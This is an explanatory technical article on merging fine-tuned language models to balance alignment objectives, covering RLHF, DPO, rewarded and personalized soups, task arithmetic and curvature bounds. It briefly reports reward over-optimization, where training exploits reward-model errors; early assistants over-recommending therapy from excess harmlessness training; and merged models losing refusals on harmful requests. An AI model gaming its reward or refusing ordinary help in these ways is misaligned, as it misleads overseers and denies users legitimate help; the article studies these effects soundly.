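# Combining alignment objectives by convex and affine mixtures of fine-tuned models

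## Training for several objectives and measuring the trade-off

To build a language model that must meet several demands at once, a developer can train separate copies of one model, each for a single objective such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and then combine them into one. The developer multiplies each copy by a number and adds the results, with the numbers chosen to sum to one. Changing the numbers changes the balance between the objectives without further training. If none of the numbers is negative, the result is a convex mixture, which lies between the trained copies. If some are negative, the result is an affine mixture that may lie outside the range of the trained copies.

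Commercial developers already combine specialist models. Cohere, for example, built Command A by training specialists and merging their parameters (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Other developers now train a final "student" model to imitate the specialists, which requires another training run.

### How a model learns one objective

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its parameters, written θ, determine those probabilities. After pre-training on a large body of text, a model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. For example, it may follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example answers until the model imitates them. The resulting checkpoint, called the reference model, has parameters θ0 and is the usual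 starting point for further training.

Training by imitation requires people to write good answers, but people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. A reward model is a second network, trained on such comparisons, that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of zero, people choose each answer half the time, and with a gap of one, they choose the higher-scoring one about 73 percent of the time.

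Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this score as a training signal. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process drifts toward text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls, a failure known as over-optimization. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximize

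average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0),

where π and π0 are the output probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second, and it is zero when they are identical. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, while a small β gives it more room to pursue reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

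The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to practical use:

π(y | x) = π0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. The optimal model then chooses the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time with β = 1, 88 percent with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1.

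Direct preference optimization (DPO) works backward from this formula. Solved for the reward, it gives r = β log(π/π0) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. The fine-tuned model and the reference model together thus define a reward, and no separate reward model is necessary. DPO trains directly on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimizes

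−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π0(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π0(y⁻ | x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

### When two objectives disagree

All of this assumes a single reward. In an example from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. From the prompt alone, the user could be preparing for a July 4th celebration, working on a school project or building explosives. A reward for helpfulness favors giving the figure with an explanation. A reward for harmlessness can favor a refusal, because a refusal gives no help to someone building explosives. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026)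 found that reward models trained on a single objective do disagree in this way.

The harmlessness objective also has a trivial solution. *Constitutional AI* (2022) points out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a milder version at Anthropic, where early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. It attributes this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal was probably enough to score very well on hostile prompts, and recognizing a hostile prompt is easier than writing a useful answer. The data was part of the problem, because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two replies. The model therefore learned what to avoid but not what an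 excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Anthropic's researchers partly fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts in training, which amounts to choosing a different balance and training again.

### One training run per balance

Scalarized training makes that choice explicit. The developer sets how much each objective matters with preference weights μ1, …, μN, which are non-negative and sum to one, then trains a model on the single reward μ1R1 + … + μNRN. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, a point of helpfulness counts more than twice as much as a point of harmlessness. This approach is known as MORL, for multi-objective reinforcement learning, or MORLHF when the rewards come from human feedback.

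Each run yields one model for one weighting of the objectives. To serve users who want different balances, the developer trains many models, stores them all, and picks the one that does best on a user's criterion. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 runs, three need 66 and four need 286. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach as unscalable for deep networks because of the computing, memory and engineering it requires. The paper proposes instead to train one model on each reward and average their parameters, which takes only one run per objective.

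A finished run may also fail to reach the trade-off its weights specify. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) examines a range of scalarization algorithms on language models and finds that training on the combined reward persistently improves some objectives while making others worse. Scalarized training is therefore an imperfect baseline for mixing methods, in addition to requiring a lot of compute.

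### Comparing sets of models

Comparing methods that each produce a whole range of models takes some vocabulary. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front, or trade-off frontier, is the set of models that no other model dominates. Take four invented models, scored from 0 to 10:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
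|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

B beats D on both objectives, so there is no reason to use D. Moving between A, B and C improves one objective but worsens the other, so these three form the front. The front depends on which models are compared. Rame and colleagues note that the true front of a real system is unknown, since a better starting checkpoint, better data or a better algorithm could push it outward. They therefore hold the rest of the training procedure constant when they compare methods.

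Hypervolume summarizes a front in one number. With helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical, each model defines a rectangle that extends from a fixed reference point, here (0, 0), to the model's scores. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, it is a volume. In this example, the area is 9 + 16 + 4 = 29. Removing D does not change it, but removing B reduces it to 17.

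The hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) sets each coordinate of that point to the lowest score on that objective across all the methods compared, minus a tenth of the range. Applying this rule to the table moves the reference point to (0.2, 0.2) and changes the hypervolume to 25.4, although the models are the same. Adding one poor method to a comparison can therefore raise every method's hypervolume. Rame and colleagues use the opposite convention and measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Hypervolumes from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same models, reward scales and reference point.

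Model B also shows a limit of scalarized training. Let μ be the weight on helpfulness. A then scores 1 + 8μ, C scores 9 − 8μ, and B scores 4 + μ. C has the highest score when μ is below one half, and A has the highest when μ is above one half. B never has the highest score, although it is on the front and is the only reasonably balanced model of the three. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and raising the score slides that line outward. The last model the line touches is always on the outer, convex boundary of the plotted points, but B lies inside that boundary, behind the straight line from A to C. A developer could send half of all prompts to A and half to C, for an average of 5 on both objectives, but every answer would then come from one of the two extreme models.

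Choosing the weights adaptively does not remove this limit. Optimistic Linear Support, a standard method that *SURF* (2026) describes, uses earlier results to pick each new weighting. It still solves one training problem per weighting, and it builds up the convex coverage set, the solutions that are best under some linear weighting. Rame and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work that small shifts in preference can change the solution a great deal. In the table, for example, moving μ from 0.49 to 0.51 replaces C with A.

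### Mixing parameters

Mixing methods replace the many training runs with arithmetic on a few source models, the fine-tuned models that go into the mixture. For models with parameters θ1, …, θn and mixing coefficients c1, …, cn, the sum c1θ1 + … + cnθn is a linear combination for any coefficients. It is an affine combination if the coefficients sum to one, and a convex combination if they also are all nonnegative. The set of all convex combinations of some models is their convex hull. For two models the hull is the straight segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. The mixing coefficients need not equal the preference weights, which describe what a user wants.

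Many papers write their mixtures in terms of task vectors instead. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to the parameters, Δi = θi − θ0. In task arithmetic, which Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, credits to Ilharco and colleagues, a developer adds several task vectors to the reference model to combine what the source models learned, or subtracts one to suppress a behavior such as toxicity. With a coefficient wi on each task vector, the mixture is θ0 + Σ wiΔi. Substituting the definition of Δi gives

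θ0 + Σ wiΔi = (1 − Σ wi) θ0 + Σ wiθi.

The coefficients on the right sum to one for any values of the wi, so every mixture of task vectors is an affine combination of the reference model and the source models, with coefficient 1 − Σ wi on the reference model. The combination is convex exactly when no wi is negative and their sum is at most one.

Suppose that a parameter is 0.20 in the reference model, 0.26 in the first source model and 0.23 in the second. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 on the two task vectors give 0.245, the plain average of the source models, because the reference model's coefficient is zero. Coefficients of 1 and 1 give θ1 + θ2 − θ0, or 0.29, which is higher than in any of the three models. The reference model's coefficient is now −1, and the mixture is an extrapolation, meaning that it lies outside the convex hull of the models combined. If each of T task vectors gets the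 same coefficient λ, the mixture is outside the hull whenever λ exceeds 1/T, which is one half for two source models and one eighth for eight.

With two source models, these combinations can be drawn in a plane, with the reference model and the two source models as the corners of a triangle. Convex combinations of the two source models make up the edge between them. Convex combinations of all three models fill the triangle, and moving from that edge toward the reference model weakens the effect of both fine-tunings. Affine combinations of all three cover the entire plane.

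| Coefficients on Δ1 and Δ2 | Coefficient of the reference model | Position on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | Middle of the top edge |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | Inside the triangle |
| 1, 1 | −1 | Above the top edge, as far from its middle as the reference model is below |
| 1.5, 0 | −0.5 | On the line from the reference model through source model 1, beyond it |
| 1.5, −0.5 | 0 | On the top edge extended past source model 1 |
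| −0.5, 0 | 1.5 | Beyond the reference model, on the side away from source model 1 |

These positions describe parameters, and a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the midpoint of two good models could in principle be useless. Combining the parameters is reasonable because the models share a starting point. Two networks trained from scratch may compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then blends unrelated units. Copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint keep that checkpoint's order. They also stay close together, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound that shows why closeness helps. The training loss of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8)‖θ1 − θ2‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. The bound applies to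 the midpoint and does not cover points on the line beyond either model.

Linear combinations whose coefficients do not sum to one generally leave the sheet. For example, adding two source models gives θ1 + θ2 = 2θ0 + Δ1 + Δ2, which doubles every parameter inherited from pre-training. Fine-tuning typically changes parameters only slightly, so this doubling outweighs what the source models learned.

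## Averaging the parameters of models trained on single objectives

In 2023, Rame and colleagues based an alignment method on this arithmetic. Their rewarded soups are convex combinations of source models, each trained on a single reward. The name alludes to model soups, an earlier technique that averages models trained on the same objective with different settings, such as learning rates, to get one better model. Rewarded soups instead combine models trained with the same settings on different rewards, to get a range of models.

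### The recipe

The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the reference model on each reward. With two rewards, the available mixtures are

θ(c) = (1 − c)θ1 + cθ2, with c between 0 and 1.

The user's preferences are used only at this stage. A developer who knows the preference weights can use them as mixing coefficients, so a user who puts a weight of 0.3 on the second reward gets c = 0.3. Otherwise, the developer tries several coefficients, scores each mixture's answers to validation prompts, and keeps the best mixture. Both methods produce a single network without further training, and running it takes no more compute than running one source model.

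News summaries from the paper show the effect. One source model learned to write complete summaries, and the other learned to write faithful ones, which add nothing the article does not support. For an article about vigilantes in Malawi, the completeness model wrote about mobs killing suspected vampires and about no-go zones declared by the United Nations and the US embassy. The faithfulness model wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The mixtures' summaries lose detail gradually as c increases, and the no-go zones still appear at c = 0.7 but not at c = 0.8.

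### Linear mode connectivity and the Pareto front

The method rests on two working hypotheses. Let Rk(θ) be the average score that reward k gives to the answers of a model with parameters θ. The connectivity hypothesis is that, for every reward k and all non-negative mixing coefficients that sum to one,

Rk(c1θ1 + … + cNθN) ≥ c1Rk(θ1) + … + cNRk(θN).

In words, a mixture scores at least as high on each reward as the average of the source models' scores, taken with the same weights. Suppose the source models are A and C from the earlier table, which scored (9, 1) and (1, 9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their midpoint must then score at least 5 on both. Splitting the prompts evenly between A and C would also give an average of 5 on both, but with the midpoint, every answer comes from one balanced model. The midpoint would also dominate model B, which scored (5, 4).

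This is a stricter form of linear mode connectivity than the usual one. Song and Zheng give the usual definition, in which two models are connected if the loss on the straight line between them never rises more than a small tolerance above the loss of the worse endpoint. Applied to each reward separately, that condition would allow a useless midpoint with scores of (1, 1). It suits models that do the same task about equally well. For models with opposite strengths, the midpoint's scores have to be compared with the interpolated scores of the endpoints.

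The coverage hypothesis is more ambitious. It holds that the set of all convex combinations,

{c1θ1 + … + cNθN : ci ≥ 0, c1 + … + cN = 1},

covers the Pareto front, so that for every point on the front some mixture has the same scores. Connectivity does not imply coverage, because a curve of mixtures can clear the straight line between the source models and still run well below the best reachable models. Since nobody knows the true front, Rame and colleagues test coverage by comparing the mixtures with scalarized training. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are simple quadratic functions of the parameters.

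If coverage holds, then for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, μ1R1 + … + μNRN, some convex mixture of the models is optimal (Lemma 1 of the paper). The proof starts from a model that maximizes this sum. That model must be on the Pareto front, since any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. By the coverage hypothesis, some mixture has the same scores as that model, and therefore the same sum. The lemma does not identify the mixing coefficients. Using the preference weights as coefficients is a convenient guess that needs to be tested separately.

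### Tests on language models

The main experiments use LLaMA-7b, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tune it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. Training changes only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the network, while the original parameters stay frozen.

In two summarization tasks, one reward model scores completeness and the other faithfulness. The mixtures trace a curve above the straight line between the two source models, as the connectivity hypothesis requires. The curve also passes through the model trained on the plain average of the two rewards. For these tasks the researchers trained a full series of scalarized models as well, which allows a comparison of hypervolumes (lower is better here):

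| Task | Rewarded soup | Scalarized training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Scalarized training was about 8 percent better on news, and the soup was about 1 percent better on Reddit posts. Near-parity is a good result for a method that needs two training runs, but it does not show that the mixtures reach the true front, since both methods could fall short of it by a similar amount.

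The other language tasks are answering technical questions from Stack Exchange, writing movie reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. For these tasks, averaging is compared with a single scalarized run that weights the rewards equally. The assistant task was also run with four source models, and their uniform average balances all four rewards reasonably well. The prompts come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but all four reward models score whether an answer is adequate, and they differ mainly in architecture and training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about averaging a helpful model with a harmless one. Outputs during training were only 16 to 32 tokens (word pieces) long, so these results do not show how averaging affects long answers.

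Averaging did not visibly damage the text. The researchers measured the summaries' perplexity, which is low when a separate language model predicts the text well. The mixtures' summaries scored between those of the two source models.

### Captions, images and a running humanoid

The most detailed experiments start from a strong captioning model and reward it on standard metrics that compare its captions with human-written ones. BLEU-1 measures how many of the caption's words also appear in the human captions, while ROUGE measures how much of the human captions the model's caption recovers. When these two metrics were combined, the soup and scalarized training performed equally well, and using the preference weights as mixing coefficients came close to the best possible choice. An average of five models, each trained on a different metric, improved on the starting model on every metric except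 CIDEr, which the starting model had already been trained to optimize.

Two further captioning results count against strict coverage. Scalarized training beat the soup when METEOR, the metric least like the others, replaced ROUGE. Adding a scalarized model to the BLEU-1 and ROUGE mixture as a third ingredient moved the front outward, which could not have happened if the original mixtures had already covered the Pareto front.

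For image generation, the team fine-tuned a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters separately on two reward models for aesthetic quality, ava and cafe. For each reward, it discarded the lower-scoring half of 10,000 generated images and trained on the rest, with more emphasis on images that scored higher. The soup's front lay above that of scalarized training. Mixtures with a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 on the cafe model beat the ava model on the ava score. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also smooths out random variation between training runs, which would explain how a soup can sometimes beat a model trained directly for the trade-off.

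With a third reward, which scored images as safe for work, scalarized training instead did better than the average of the three source models. The safety score tended to rise as image quality fell, because the detector flags poor images less often. This conflict is more like the tension between harmlessness and helpfulness than a conflict between two measures of beauty is. The authors accept that their method is likely to do worse when rewards are fully antagonistic, because such rewards pull the source models further apart and may break the connectivity between them.

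In one experiment, a simulated humanoid's reward is its speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions, so a larger α makes it move more cautiously. One source model was trained with α = 0 and the other with α = 1. Averaging the two rewards gives exactly the reward with α = 0.5, so the mixtures can be compared directly with a model trained on that reward. That model scored slightly above the soup's front, but the mixtures still beat the straight line between the scores of the risky model (α = 0) and the cautious one (α = 1).

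In the remaining tests, the models answered questions about images or located objects in them. For the object location task, the team trained separate source models on small, medium and large objects. The uniform average of these models only matched the starting model's performance, but scalarized training on all three sizes did no better.

### Two runs against many

The saving in training runs grows quickly with the number of rewards. With five rewards, covering the reward weights in steps of 0.1 would take 1,001 scalarized training runs, compared with 5 for a rewarded soup.

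A developer could serve most users reasonably well without the full grid, so Rame and colleagues also estimated how many scalarized runs are needed to match the soup. They assumed that users' preference weights on the second reward are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each user receives either the best of 11 mixtures of the two source models or the best of M scalarized models. When M is small, many users get a model trained for a different weighting, and the soup has the higher average reward. Scalarized training matches it only when M is well above two.

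Averaging saves training runs only when a developer wants several balances between the objectives. A developer who wants only one weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness needs a single scalarized run, whereas the soup needs two. Searching for good coefficients also takes compute, because each candidate mixture has to generate answers for the reward models to score. This takes far less compute than training, but the number of candidates grows with the number of rewards as quickly as the number of scalarized runs does. Using the preference weights as coefficients avoids the search.

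### Why averaging can work

The link between averaging and scalarized training is exact at the start. Let Li be the loss for objective i, which falls as the reward rises. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, source model i has the parameters θ0 − η∇Li(θ0). Averaging the source models with the preference weights as coefficients gives

θ0 − η(μ1∇L1(θ0) + … + μN∇LN(θ0)),

which is one step of scalarized training. The two procedures separate from the second step on, because each source model then computes its gradient at a different place.

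Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, build on this observation with a family of methods that average the source models every m steps and restart all of them from the average. The method is scalarized training when m = 1 and a rewarded soup when m is the whole length of training. Their bound on the final loss contains a term in (m − 1)², which reflects how far the source models drift between merges, but another term can shrink as m grows. They suggest that a moderate m may be best. The bound assumes that each loss is a convex function of the parameters, which is false for real networks, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their size.

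A separate argument covers source models that have trained for longer but remain close together. Let f(x, θ) be a model's output for the input x, and let g be the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters at the mixture θ(c). To first order,

f(x, θ1) ≈ f(x, θ(c)) + c g·(θ1 − θ2),

f(x, θ2) ≈ f(x, θ(c)) − (1 − c) g·(θ1 − θ2).

Multiplying the first line by 1 − c and the second by c, then adding them, makes the gradient terms cancel. What remains is

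(1 − c) f(x, θ1) + c f(x, θ2) ≈ f(x, θ(c)).

An ensemble of two models runs both on the same input and averages their outputs. Averaging the models' parameters instead gives a single model whose output approximates the ensemble's, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the source models.

A one-parameter example shows how quickly the error grows with the distance between the models. Suppose a model outputs the square of its parameter. Models with parameters 1.0 and 1.2 output 1.00 and 1.44, which average to 1.22, while the model at the midpoint outputs 1.21. If the second parameter is 2.0 instead, the outputs average 2.50 and the midpoint model outputs 2.25. The distance is five times as large, and the error grows from 0.01 to 0.25, a factor of 25.

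In the captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues also ran the real ensemble, which did better than the averaged parameters. But the ensemble runs both networks for every caption, which doubles the compute needed for inference, and five source models would need five times as much. Averaging parameters gives up some quality to avoid this extra compute.

All of this depends on the source models staying close in parameters, and they do so mainly because they share a starting point. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes fine-tuned checkpoints as sharing a long optimization history and differing only by the last update. Their large number of parameters may also help, although neither property guarantees that any two checkpoints will merge safely. Models that are close in parameters also tend to work in similar ways. Song and Zheng cite research in which models that relied on fundamentally different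 features could not be joined by a simple low-loss path.

Rame and colleagues noted in 2023 that, for models with no shared starting point, aligning their internal units before averaging had been only moderately successful. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li, 2026) describes a more successful method, which learns transformations of both models that rearrange their parameters without changing what they compute. For medium-sized language models, the loss on a standard text corpus then barely rises along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. A shared start is therefore no longer strictly necessary, but it is still much the easiest way to get this connectivity, and a developer who trains the source models gets it without extra work.

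*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports good results from averaging a pre-trained robot controller with its fine-tuned version, but acknowledges that why this works so well is not fully understood. The paper favors an explanation from earlier research, that training tends to stop at the edge of a region of low error and averaging moves the model toward the middle, where the training loss is often slightly worse but performance on new data is better.

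### Combining personal preferences

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to individual users. It defined three dimensions with two opposite preferences each: an answer can suit an elementary school student or a PhD student, be concise or very informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one preference from each dimension, which gives eight combinations. The researchers trained one model per preference, using PPO and low-rank adapters on Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, and averaged the three models matching the user's choices.

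Their closest competitor was a single model trained on all eight combinations. It received the preferences as instructions in the prompt and, as its reward, the average of three scores. This is a form of scalarized training in which the prompt does the job of the preference weights. The table gives each method's average win rate, in percent, against the other five:

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
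|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Starting model with preferences in the prompt | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Supervised training on all six preferences | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Scalarized training with preferences in the prompt | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2 | 55.3 |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the averaged models to scalarized training 53 percent of the time, but people preferred them only 44 percent of the time. The human judgments are more trustworthy because GPT-4 had also labeled the data used to train the reward models. Both sets of results come from only 50 prompts, which the researchers also used to choose which checkpoints to evaluate, so the results may overstate how well the trained models perform. A fair reading is that averaging clearly beat the untrained starting model and came close to scalarized training.

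The case for averaging is stronger when preferences change. Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations from 8 to 16. The scalarized model had to be retrained on all 16, while averaging needed only two new source models. GPT-4 preferred the averaged models' answers 59 percent of the time. With ten dimensions of two preferences each, averaging would need 20 source models to cover 1,024 combinations.

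This experiment tests whether one model can have several separate qualities at once, which is an easier problem than a trade-off between them. No mixture combines "concise" with "very informative", since a user chooses one or the other. When GPT-4 judged which answer was better in general, ordinary RLHF came first, and the personalized models made by averaging did only about as well as the starting model.

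### Moving between writing styles

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) studied whether changing the coefficients has a predictable effect across the whole convex hull, whereas Rame and colleagues looked for good mixtures and Jang and colleagues for preferred ones. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis tested the style attributes of sentiment, politeness, formality, simplicity and humor. For each attribute, they used supervised training, with no reward model, to fine-tune two copies of Llama-2-7b on text from opposite extremes, such as formal and informal writing.

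They also used low-rank adapters, which store the change to a parameter matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices. The mixture averages the products:

θ0 + cB1A1 + (1 − c)B2A2.

Averaging the B and A matrices separately would give a different model, because the product of the averages would include terms such as B1A2 that belong to neither source model.

The researchers compared the mixtures with custom models trained on blended data, such as 30 percent formal and 70 percent informal text, which is the supervised counterpart of scalarized training. Classifiers scored the style of the generated stories from 0 to 1. The mixtures' scores differed from those of the custom models by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.109 and 0.152 for two methods that combine output probabilities instead. Formality differed by only 0.006, while humor differed the most, at 0.105. Politeness, formality and simplicity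 rose almost linearly with the coefficient, whereas sentiment and humor flattened out near the extremes. A user who raises the humor coefficient from 0.9 to 1 may therefore notice little difference.

The result held for four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, with average errors between 0.053 and 0.062. The lead over the better of the two rival methods was smaller on these models, and only 0.005 on Llama-2-13b (0.053 against 0.058).

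Mixing several attributes can cause entanglement, where changing one attribute's coefficient also shifts another attribute. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found little entanglement for most combinations, likely because the parameter changes for different attributes were nearly at right angles to each other. Sentiment, politeness and simplicity could be mixed in any proportion, and each score rose steadily with its own coefficient.

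Humor, formality and simplicity worked less well together. Mixtures dominated by one of the other source models could also score high on humor or formality, so evenly balanced mixtures were the most neutral. As a result, increasing the humorous model's share could lower the humor score at first. In tests of attribute pairs, sentiment was the attribute most affected by changes in the other. Moving from the non-humorous to the humorous model shifted the sentiment score by 0.038 on average, and moving from impolite to polite shifted it by 0.034. The average shift was below 0.02 for every other pair. Even for correlated attributes, the controls worked as expected until the coefficient on the interfering attribute passed roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

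Some of these correlations may come from language itself, since polite text is often formal. Harmlessness and helpfulness could be correlated in the same way. Most style attributes were easy to combine because they were orthogonal, but objectives that conflict on the same prompts may not be orthogonal.

### Longer training and weaker refusals

Later work has tested how close the source models must stay. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for news summaries and captions and still found good fronts. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained source models for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety, using three sizes of Qwen 3.5. They saved checkpoints at training lengths from a quarter to five times the length that gave the lowest loss on held-out data.

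Simple averaging worked best when the source models had trained for 25 to 75 percent of the length that was best for each model on its own. At five times that length, the averaged model had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy, and up to 45 points on individual tasks such as mathematics. The models that perform best individually are therefore not necessarily the best ones to average. The contrast with rewarded soups may come partly from the training method, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point, while ordinary supervised training has no such constraint.

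The source models nevertheless remained fairly well connected. Kozodoi and colleagues measured the loss barrier between each pair, which is the highest loss on the line between the two models minus the average loss of the endpoints. The barrier grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. They conclude that the low-rank adapters kept the models in the same region, and that averaging failed because it passed on each specialist's idiosyncratic changes. A low barrier between pairs is therefore weak evidence that an average of five models will do its tasks well.

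Other studies report problems with merging even when the aim is alignment. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025), which merges image and video models trained on different preferences, reports that some mixing ratios produced models that other models dominated, and suggests that the source models may have settled in separate regions of low loss. Qing and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, tested three popular merging methods and found that merging for alignment can degrade the generated text. Unlike rewarded soups, those methods do more than take a convex average, so the finding does not contradict the earlier perplexity results. It does mean that a reward score alone is not enough to approve a mixture.

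Averaging weakens safety behavior more directly. In the experiments by Kozodoi and colleagues, the safety model is one of five models being averaged, so its task vector has a coefficient of one fifth. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the averaged 4-billion-parameter model refused at most about 25 percent of requests, and the smaller averaged models refused less than 13 percent. The 25 percent result came from source models trained for the best length. Merging the same source models with TIES, which drops small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts before combining the rest, raised the refusal rate to 53.5 percent. With source models trained for three times the best length, TIES reached 68.5 percent and simple averaging 17 percent.

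## Where simple averages fall short, and training the source models on mixed objectives

Simple averaging sometimes fails because of how the source models were trained: they drift apart, or a specialist's idiosyncratic changes survive the merge. It can also fail for geometric reasons, even in a two-parameter problem where every training run succeeds and no barrier separates the source models.

### The role of curvature

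Rame and colleagues prove their two hypotheses by assuming quadratic rewards. A quadratic reward has one peak and falls with the square of the distance from it. Any smooth reward looks roughly like this close to its peak, so the assumption is reasonable for models that stay near each other. They also assume that each training run reaches the peak of its own reward.

How steeply a reward falls away from its peak depends on its curvature. In the simplest case, each reward has the same curvature in every direction:

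Ri(θ) = Ri(θi) − ai‖θ − θi‖²,

where ai is a positive number. For a user with preference weights μ1, …, μN, setting the gradient of the weighted reward to zero gives the best model:

θ* = (μ1a1θ1 + … + μNaNθN) / (μ1a1 + … + μNaN).

This is a convex combination of the source models, so a rewarded soup contains the best model for every user. But the best mixing coefficients are proportional to μiai, not to the preference weights μi. If a user cares equally about two rewards and the second has four times the curvature of the first, the best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. The preference weights are the best coefficients for every user only when all the curvatures are equal.

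In a real network, a reward can be very sensitive to one parameter and almost indifferent to another. A second result covers this case for two rewards. Let aij be the curvature of reward i along parameter j, and assume that the parameters do not interact. If μ is the preference weight on the second reward, the best value of parameter j is still an average of its values in the two source models, with this coefficient on the second:

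cj = μa2j / ((1 − μ)a1j + μa2j).

A parameter that matters mostly to the second reward should therefore stay close to its value in the second model. A rewarded soup applies the same coefficient c to every parameter, so it cannot set each parameter separately. Its shortfall in weighted reward is the sum of pj(c − cj)² over all parameters, where cj is the ideal coefficient for parameter j and pj = ((1 − μ)a1j + μa2j)(θ1j − θ2j)². This shortfall grows as the ideal coefficients differ more from one another.

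To bound this loss, let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any one parameter. Suppose also that each reward falls by the same amount Δ between its own source model and the other one. Then even the best choice of c falls short of the true optimum by at most

μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M] × Δ.

The bound is zero when M = 1. With equal preference weights, it is 3 percent of Δ for M = 2, 9 percent for M = 4 and 17 percent for M = 10, and it approaches 25 percent as M grows.

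In the limiting case, the first reward depends only on a parameter x and the second only on a parameter y. A model that takes x from the first source model and y from the second maximizes both rewards. The midpoint goes only halfway on each parameter and loses a quarter of Δ on each reward. Linear interpolation between the source models' scores would lose half of Δ, so the midpoint comfortably satisfies the connectivity hypothesis, but the coverage hypothesis still fails.

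Rame and colleagues use the bound to explain why their method does worse on conflicting rewards. More diverse rewards probably differ more in curvature, which raises M and weakens the guarantee. The bound explains the direction of this effect but not its size, because it gives no value of M for a real language model.

### An example with two parameters

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, turn this weakness into a small worked example. A model has only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

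r1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²,

r2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The first reward peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so these points are the source models. The rewards are equally sensitive to x, but the second is four times as sensitive to y. A user who cares equally about both rewards would get the plain average of the source models, (2, 0). It scores −2 on the first reward and −5 on the second, a mean of −3.5. The best model for this user is (2, −0.6), with a mean of −2.6. Its x is halfway between the source models, but its y is four-fifths of the way from the first to the second.

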